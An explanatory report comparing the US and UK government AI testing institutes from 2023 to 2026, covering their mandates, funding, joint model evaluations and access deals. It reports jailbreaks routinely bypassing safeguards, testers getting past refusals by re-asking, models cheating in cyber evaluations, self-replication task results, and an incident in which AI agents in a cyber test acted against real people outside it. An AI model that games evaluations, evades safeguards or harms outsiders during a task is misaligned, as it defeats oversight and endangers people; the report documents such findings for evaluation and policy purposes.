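# The US AI Safety Institute and CAISI compared with the UK AI Security Institute

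## How the two institutes were set up, 2023 and 2024

The AI Security Institute (the UK institute) and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, the US centre) are government bodies that test the most capable AI models for abilities that could do serious harm. Britain and the United States launched them in the same week, at the start of November 2023, under the same name, AI Safety Institute. The UK institute took its present name in February 2025. The US centre became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. The last change is part of a wider switch across the whole federal government from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

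The US centre has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its current tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The UK institute began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 the Prime Minister divided DSIT's functions among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

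A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. An evaluation is a structured test of such a model. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model can find a flaw in a piece of software or correct a faulty laboratory protocol. Others measure safeguards, the training and filters that developers add to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Testers try to get round these with "jailbreaks", inputs designed to draw out answers that the model should refuse. A high capability score can indicate benefits as well as risks, since a model that finds software flaws can help defenders as well as attackers.

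Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model by an outside body before the developer releases it, so that the developer can fix problems before the public has the model. The outside body needs access to the model to do this, and in 2023 neither the US nor the UK had a law that would provide it.

### From taskforce to institute in Britain

On 24 April 2023, the UK government under Rishi Sunak announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce ("foundation model" was then a common term for large general-purpose models). In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers said that besides safety they wanted "sovereign" national capability, AI in public services and openings for British firms, and that they expected the taskforce to spend the money on infrastructure and procurement. They modelled it on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, with experts from outside government and a direct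 line to the Prime Minister.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report, became chair of the taskforce in June. His AI investments posed a potential conflict of interest, and his terms included selling personal holdings in firms that built foundation models or safety tools for them. By then the taskforce was prioritising safety research because Britain was to host the first global AI safety summit that autumn. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* also reported that AI companies had promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models, more than four months before either institute existed.

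By the autumn the body had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak announced on 26 October that it would become a permanent institute (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute launched on 2 November, at the close of the Bletchley Park summit, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. It kept the safety research and evaluations, while the work on public-sector uses and national capability stayed in DSIT (Markson 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). This made it much narrower than the body ministers had funded in April. Its founding mission, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* overview, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

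### A new institute inside NIST

President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023, and his administration announced the American institute days later, during the Bletchley summit. In a statement published with the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised that the two bodies would work "in lockstep". Hogarth's team had already been working since the summer, whereas the American institute had no director until Elizabeth Kelly took the post in February 2024. In April Raimondo named Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety.

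The UK institute had much more money than the US centre. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief by the Brussels think tank CFG, lists £100 million for the UK institute against $10 million for the US centre in 2024/25. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the British sum was start-up funding for a taskforce with broader aims, while the American one covered a single year. The difference in how long each body could count on its funding may be more telling. CFG reports that the British government had committed to maintaining the institute's 2024/25 level of yearly funding until 2030, while Congress set the US centre's allocation year by year.

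The UK institute recruited heavily from the AI laboratories. By CFG's count, its team had more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier laboratories 81 days after the institute named its leader. By then it had also brought in the academics Yarin Gal and David Krueger as research leads, and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio as an adviser. It later roughly tripled its frontier laboratory experience, with hires such as Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in building the institute's technical research. The AI Security Institute describes its design as "like a startup in the government".

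CFG counts days only from when a leader was in place, which leaves out the three months that the US centre spent without one. This makes the US centre look as quick as the UK institute, because it had Christiano by day 74. He was also a single prominent hire rather than a research team. NIST could offer more than a century of work on measurement and standards, and colleagues elsewhere in the federal government who knew the threats at first hand. For the second joint test, the US centre borrowed specialists from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

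CFG adds that some laboratories said they chose to work with the UK institute because it did the best work. This is weak evidence at most, because CFG calls it anecdotal and names no company.

### Access by consent

Neither institute was created by statute. British ministers created theirs by announcement and set out its functions in a policy paper presented to Parliament, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The American institute followed from an executive order, which a later president can revoke. Neither could block a release or compel a developer to hand over a model. CFG contrasts them with the EU AI Office, which enforces binding law under the AI Act.

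The institutes therefore depended on what companies would agree to. In Britain that meant the promise of June 2023, then a deal at Bletchley for the institute to test models before release. Landi (2023) reported the deal the same day in *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’, Rishi Sunak says*. After Bletchley, the institute relied on good working relations with each laboratory.

The US centre got its access later and more formally. On 29 August 2024 it announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the centre would receive major new models from each company before and after public release. The memoranda also provided for joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The centre planned to work closely with the UK institute in giving the companies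 feedback on possible safety improvements.

The American arrangements differed from the British ones in that named companies signed a framework that also covered the period after release, but they were no more enforceable. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as "non-legally binding", and the US centre has since renegotiated them. The memoranda covered only two developers, but within three months they had led to the first joint report either body had published on a model tested before its release.

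### The two joint tests

The first report, on 19 November 2024, concerned an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second, on 18 December, concerned OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. For both reports, each institute ran its own tests and the two then compared methods and findings, so the testing was joint only in a loose sense. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts the word in quotation marks.

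In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it in a sealed virtual machine and added the result to the next prompt. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. In the cyber tests, the goal was to find a "flag", usually a random string hidden in a target system. The main score was the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts.

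The US centre tested cyber skills with Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. Private tasks are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data, so a model is less likely to solve them from memory. British experts graded each task by the level of skill it required. The levels included "technical non-expert", which might be a software engineer with little or no security knowledge, and "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

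The table gives the main scores, with the best result among the older reference models in brackets.

| Test | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet, November 2024 | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber tasks, non-expert level | UK | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Cyber tasks, apprentice level | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
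| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Sonnet came out slightly ahead of its predecessors on most of these tests, but o1 came out ahead only on Cybench. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved every Cybench challenge that any reference model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. This is stronger evidence of o1's lead than the ten-point gap in average scores, because each average had a standard error of about eight points.

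The scores are noisier than they look in the table. The November tests covered four models: the upgraded Sonnet, the older Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. The same four were the reference models in December. If each institute ran all four both times, their best score on an unchanged test should have stayed the same. It stayed at 35% on Cybench, but fell from 57% to 49% on the American machine-learning tasks and rose from 47% to 58% on British general reasoning. Changes to the tasks or the agent software might explain these shifts, but either way a gap of a few points between two models means very little. The apprentice-level score was based on 13 or 14 tasks, so one more success would have raised it by about seven points.

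Both bodies ran biology tests, but only the US centre published its results, so outsiders cannot compare their work in what is arguably the highest-stakes field. The US centre used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks, with a human baseline from PhD-level biologists. Sonnet fell well short of the experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and matched them on reading tables. With a programming tool that included biology software, Sonnet slightly outscored them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 performed about as well as the best reference models. The tests measured ordinary research skill, and the centre did not examine what Sonnet knew about biological weapons.

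The institutes tested safeguards in the Sonnet round but not in the o1 round. The US centre tried publicly available jailbreaks, and most of them worked. The UK institute added private ones and found that it could "routinely" get past the safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls this result consistent with earlier research on other systems. The copy of o1 that the testers received lacked some of the protections planned for the public version.

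The testers acknowledged that these tests settled little. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes were then called, warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had worked in a short window and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so users with more time might get more out of the model. The problem with o1 was more basic, because the early version described in the second technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) often failed to use its tools or format its output properly. The testers adapted their software to help it recover, but the UK institute still declined to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. The UK institute's cyber suite also had only two tasks at expert level and none at the level of a state-backed attacker.

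Both companies saw initial findings before they released the models. The public saw them four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's. Any influence the tests had on either release was therefore private and depended on the developer's willingness to take the findings into account.

The scores are now out of date as a guide to what AI can do. On its *o1* page, the research group Epoch AI ranks the model first of the 86 it tracked when o1 was released, and joint 124th of 248 in 2026.

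Both institutes were also recruiting partners. Raimondo had announced an international network of AI safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That autumn the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint exercise, testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). They deliberately chose well-established public benchmarks because, NIST explained, the aim was to learn how to run a test together, not to discover anything new about the model. The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first full meeting in San Francisco in November, two weeks after American voters elected Donald Trump. CFG had noted before the vote that nobody knew what his presidency would mean for US AI policy.

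## The turn from safety to security in 2025

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names within five months of Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025, but in different circumstances. The British minister who renamed his institute promised that its work would continue as before, while staff at the American institute spent the spring not knowing whether they would keep their jobs.

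### A new name in Britain

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, days after an international AI summit in Paris. He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, still the chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start. But Kyle added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office to study problems such as AI-made child sexual abuse images. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

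He also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that other DSIT programmes were handling those subjects. The change probably affected little of the institute's core testing, since neither of the 2024 joint tests had measured bias.

The main motive appears to have been economic. The government had opened the year with a plan for growth through AI. In his Munich speech, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but added that Britain would see none of the benefits unless it could mitigate the risks. The press release that announced the institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. A separate unit had negotiated the agreement, but the government was now seeking to work with a company whose models its own institute tested. The evidence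 that the Paris summit contributed to the change is mostly its timing.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, objected to the new defence partnership. It argued that frontier models have security weaknesses, so using them in defence could endanger national security.

### Cuts and a new name in America

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI soon after taking office, which removed the policy behind the institute but, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, did not abolish the institute itself. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, left in early February, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and the administration took none of the institute's staff to the Paris AI summit. News then broke that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its semiconductor programme. Axios' *NIST prepares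 to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) described the institute as "gutted". A former Commerce official told Axios (2025) that being "allergic" to the word safety might do no short-term harm, but that losing sight of the most powerful models would be dangerous later.

The dismissals in early March were much smaller. Axios (2025) put them at 73 probationary employees, including 42 in the semiconductor offices and no technical staff. But *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) reports that more than 700 people left NIST over the whole of 2025, and that the agency shrank by 17%. Only about 80 of them took the government's offer of paid resignation, and the personnel data show no formal layoffs at NIST. A federal hiring freeze made it hard to replace those who left. The agency's Information Technology Laboratory, a separate unit that works with the US centre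 on standards, lost about 89 people and had 289 at the start of 2026, its director said in CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026).

These figures show that the US institute's parent agency lost roughly a sixth of its staff, but not how many of the institute's own testers left. The British institute was growing at the same time, and by December the UK government (2025) claimed that its institute had the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body.

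At the end of May, the administration still planned to keep "safety" in the US institute's name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement left the institute's duties largely unchanged. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

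### The two mandates

The table sets Kyle's announcement and letter beside Lutnick's statement.

| Subject | UK institute, February 2025 | US centre, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to study | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Subjects set aside | Bias, freedom of speech | None by name |
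| Loss of human control over AI | A possibility to study now | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | Test models from any country, open or closed | Assess "adversary" systems for capability, adoption, hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| Partners in government | Home Office, defence laboratory, cyber security centre | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, intelligence agencies |
| Role towards industry | No new role | Industry's main contact in government; voluntary agreements and standards |
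| Role abroad | No new role | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation; secure US dominance of AI standards |

The word "parallel" best fits the first row. Both governments wanted their testers to focus on weapons and cyberattacks and to work more closely with the security services, and neither government gave its testers any power to compel a company.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" is harder to interpret. It could exclude loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it, because in 2025 the evidence for that danger came mostly from controlled experiments. But Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, and told Onwurah that Britain could not afford to ignore risks arising from the models themselves.

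Lutnick gave the small American centre the jobs of both measuring the dangers of AI and lobbying against other countries' AI rules. The British institute has no equivalent of the lobbying role. A foreign regulator might reasonably wonder which of the centre's two jobs had shaped a given report.

American commentators disagreed about how much had changed. In a statement MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission". Carvao (2025) saw a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competition. CAISI's reports in autumn 2025 fit Carvao's reading better, but its work with American developers fits Carson's.

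### American reports on Chinese models

In July the administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The first appeared on 30 September and covered three models from DeepSeek, which releases its models with open weights. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and other agencies.

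NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. In security tests using a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. CAISI also found that one American model matched V3.1's performance at 35% lower cost.

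CAISI also asked models politically sensitive questions and measured how often their answers repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did.

In December CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. It judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model when it was released, though behind the leading American ones. The table gives the main scores from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, as percentages of tasks solved.

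| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
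| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

The American lead was large in cyber tasks and small in general knowledge, and Kimi had the top score on one mathematics test. The result also depends heavily on the reference model. DeepSeek V3.1 trailed GPT-5 on all eight benchmarks but beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of them. The comparison with gpt-oss is more useful to a company choosing a model to run on its own machines, and it runs counter to the headline that DeepSeek "lags behind".

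Kimi's answers to questions in Chinese agreed with about 26% of party talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had since added questions.

The harshest critic of the DeepSeek report was Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He builds uncensored open models, so he has a stake in the argument. He called the report industrial policy and noted that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spying in the models. He argued that sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China is a real risk, but that it disappears when users run the model on their own computers. He also objected that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias and had used private benchmarks that outsiders could not check.

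Some of Hartford's criticisms are weak. He wrote that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open. Private benchmarks are a normal precaution against memorised answers. His criticism of the evaluation's purpose is stronger. Lutnick used the results to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the results would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

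Defenders of the report, such as Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, focused on its findings. Kaushik told Axios that it confirmed old warnings that Chinese models were easier to subvert. That would matter to anyone deploying them, whatever Lutnick's motives. CAISI does not seem to have answered the trade-policy charge directly. On a 2026 page about a later DeepSeek model, NIST describes two of the centre's nine benchmarks as "held-out and uncontaminated", which gives a reason for keeping tests private. This does not explain the choice of whose models to report on. In both 2025 reports, the American models appeared only as reference points.

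### British reports without names

The UK AI Security Institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report describes trends across the field and, by design, does not compare named models or developers.

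In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. The best models of late 2025 completed about half, and one had completed tasks that usually require ten years of experience. In biology, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus when they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone. The institute also bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat one system's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another system released six months later.

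The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not identify the system that took ten minutes, although customers and regulators would want to know. The American reports are more useful in this respect, but CAISI had an easier task because it could test open-weight Chinese models without anyone's permission. The UK institute depends on the goodwill of developers for access to their unreleased systems, and it would probably have lost some of that access if it had published a ranking.

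The report also shows that the word "security" had barely narrowed the research. Its chapter on loss of control reports that the best success rate on simplified self-replication tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The institute had seen no model try to copy itself, or deliberately underperform in a test, without prompting. It also continued to study AI's effects on society, including emotional reliance on chatbots. In *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), the institute's director wrote that its study of political persuasion, with more than 76,000 participants, had appeared in the journal *Science*.

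Much of the institute's other output was for researchers to use. Inspect is its free, open-source software for building and running evaluations, with companion tools for cyber tests and for isolating the model under test. Beaumont said its users included governments, companies and universities. The institute's Alignment Project also funds outside teams working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI and Microsoft later joined the project's backers, according to Security on Screen's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Lutnick's list of tasks for CAISI included no comparable funding of alignment research.

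### Work with OpenAI and Anthropic

The clearest direct comparison of the two bodies in 2025 comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which worked with both and each published an account of the collaboration on 12 September.

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI later tested the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The UK institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It started in May, met OpenAI's staff about once a week and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, many of which led to fixes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also describes the access OpenAI gave for this work, which included unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed and internal policy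 documents.

The UK team's dozen reports and the two flaws CAISI found can't be used to compare their skill, because the UK team had months and unusually deep access, while CAISI was examining a single product in what OpenAI called a preliminary step. CAISI's findings show that it still had people capable of demanding technical work four months after the dismissals at NIST.

Anthropic gave both bodies early versions of the filters that protect its models, along with models at several levels of protection. Their testers found weaknesses before and after release, and in one case the company redesigned its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the testers jointly, so it can't be used to rank the two bodies. In NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*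 (2025), CAISI described the research as a partnership with the UK institute. The companies chose what to disclose and had little reason to publicize weaknesses they had failed to fix.

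## Model testing and access to models in 2026

In 2026 the UK institute published results for American models by name, which it had avoided doing in its December 2025 trends report. The US centre also tested American models, but the three model evaluations it is known to have published that year were all of Chinese models. The White House took over decisions about who could see new American models first, and in September the UK institute lost its priority.

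### British tests of American models

In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's cyber abilities and reported continued improvement on hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. It then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to solve one of those simulations from start to finish. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July, reports that both models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had seen since testing began.

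By late October the institute had published about 40 posts that year, on subjects from fraud to the monitoring systems inside AI companies. Some give reasons to be careful with the institute's own scores. One found that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Another showed that giving models a larger computing budget changes both their measured ability and how fast the field appears to advance.

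On 4 August the institute disclosed a serious incident of its own, in which AI agents in a routine cyber test had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5, a later model in the same family, and reports that 9 of 43 runs were affected. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, which was their standard practice at the time but no longer is.

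### How far open-weight models trail

Both bodies spent much of the year measuring the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones. A developer can monitor a closed model for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, but it permanently loses those options once it publishes the weights. The gap is therefore roughly how long defenders have to prepare, using the best closed models, before anyone can run a similarly capable model without safeguards.

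The UK institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short cyber tasks, from non-expert to expert level, with five attempts at each. The second was a group of "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must break into step by step. The main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

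The US centre instead combined many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the record of successes and failures. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times DeepSeek's odds.

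The table compares the two bodies' findings on the two Chinese open-weight models that both tested. GLM-5.2 comes from the developer Z.ai.

| Model | Tester | What it measured | Performed like | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US | Five fields combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK | Simulated network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
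| GLM-5.2 | US | All fields combined | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The agreement on GLM-5.2 is the best evidence here, because the two bodies used different methods and matched its cyber ability to the same American model. The UK institute's headline estimate, which put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, is less well supported. It fits GLM-5.2 well, but DeepSeek V4 Pro fell outside it on the simulated network. The 2025 figures come from internal tests that the institute had not published, so outsiders can't check how much of the narrowing is real. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks to test on, and it warns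 that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jumps of April.

A model's price matters to attackers, as well as its ability. The UK institute estimated that a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again.

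CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro was more careful than its 2025 report on DeepSeek. The model was about two months behind the leaders by DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI found that it came within three points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private software test. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which answers the suspicion that it picked ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The cyber score is the weak point because CAISI estimated it from only part of the test.

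CAISI (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but appeared harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. This resistance offers limited protection, because people who run the model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards.

The British report compares open models with closed ones and lists the benefits of openness, including privacy and lower cost, while CAISI's charts plot American models against Chinese ones.

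### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two bodies published a quick joint assessment of only the model's cyber capabilities on 23 July and updated it in August. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) calls the results preliminary and explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

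One test, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The early stages include reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. Later the model must read and write memory that should be off limits, then take control of what the program does. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The other test was The Last Ones, with ten attempts.

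| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws taken to code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions of the network attack | None reported | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

The assessment's text gives no average for American models on ExploitBench. ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a South China Morning Post story, puts it at 76.2%, against 32.2% for Kimi. Kimi's entire score came from the earlier stages of building an attack on a browser engine, because it never completed an attack by reaching code execution.

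The network result is more worrying than the average suggests, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. If one run reached step 32 and the mean was 17, the other nine stopped at about step 15 on average. The testers concluded that Kimi could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" without human help, once someone had told it to and given it access to the network. Less than three months earlier, GPT-5.5 had been only the second model to finish one of the UK institute's simulations. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports, so anyone with enough hardware can now run the model.

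The testers also cautioned against reading too much into that success. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a path for it to find. Kimi's overall cyber rating rested on ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than other models' ratings.

The comparison with American models shows which models are most capable, but it overstates the advantage a criminal would get from choosing a publicly available American model. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas the public versions have them on. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

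Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the assessment to declare American dominance in AI, as he had with the DeepSeek report in 2025. The findings support a clear American lead in two kinds of hacking, but they don't cover science, software engineering or price. A Chinese model also completed a network attack unaided, which makes the report an odd one to celebrate. The UK institute concluded more narrowly in its own summary that Kimi trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability.

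### Washington decides who gets access

At the start of 2026, American developers still decided for themselves which governments could test their models, and the US centre had agreements only with OpenAI and Anthropic. In early May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that NIST announced a task force from several agencies to test models before release. The UK institute announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May, covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience.

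On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models for national security risks. Developers would give the federal government access for up to a month before public release. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the government gets access to these models before any other "trusted partner". The order therefore placed allies after the US government, though Britain did not feel the effect until three months later.

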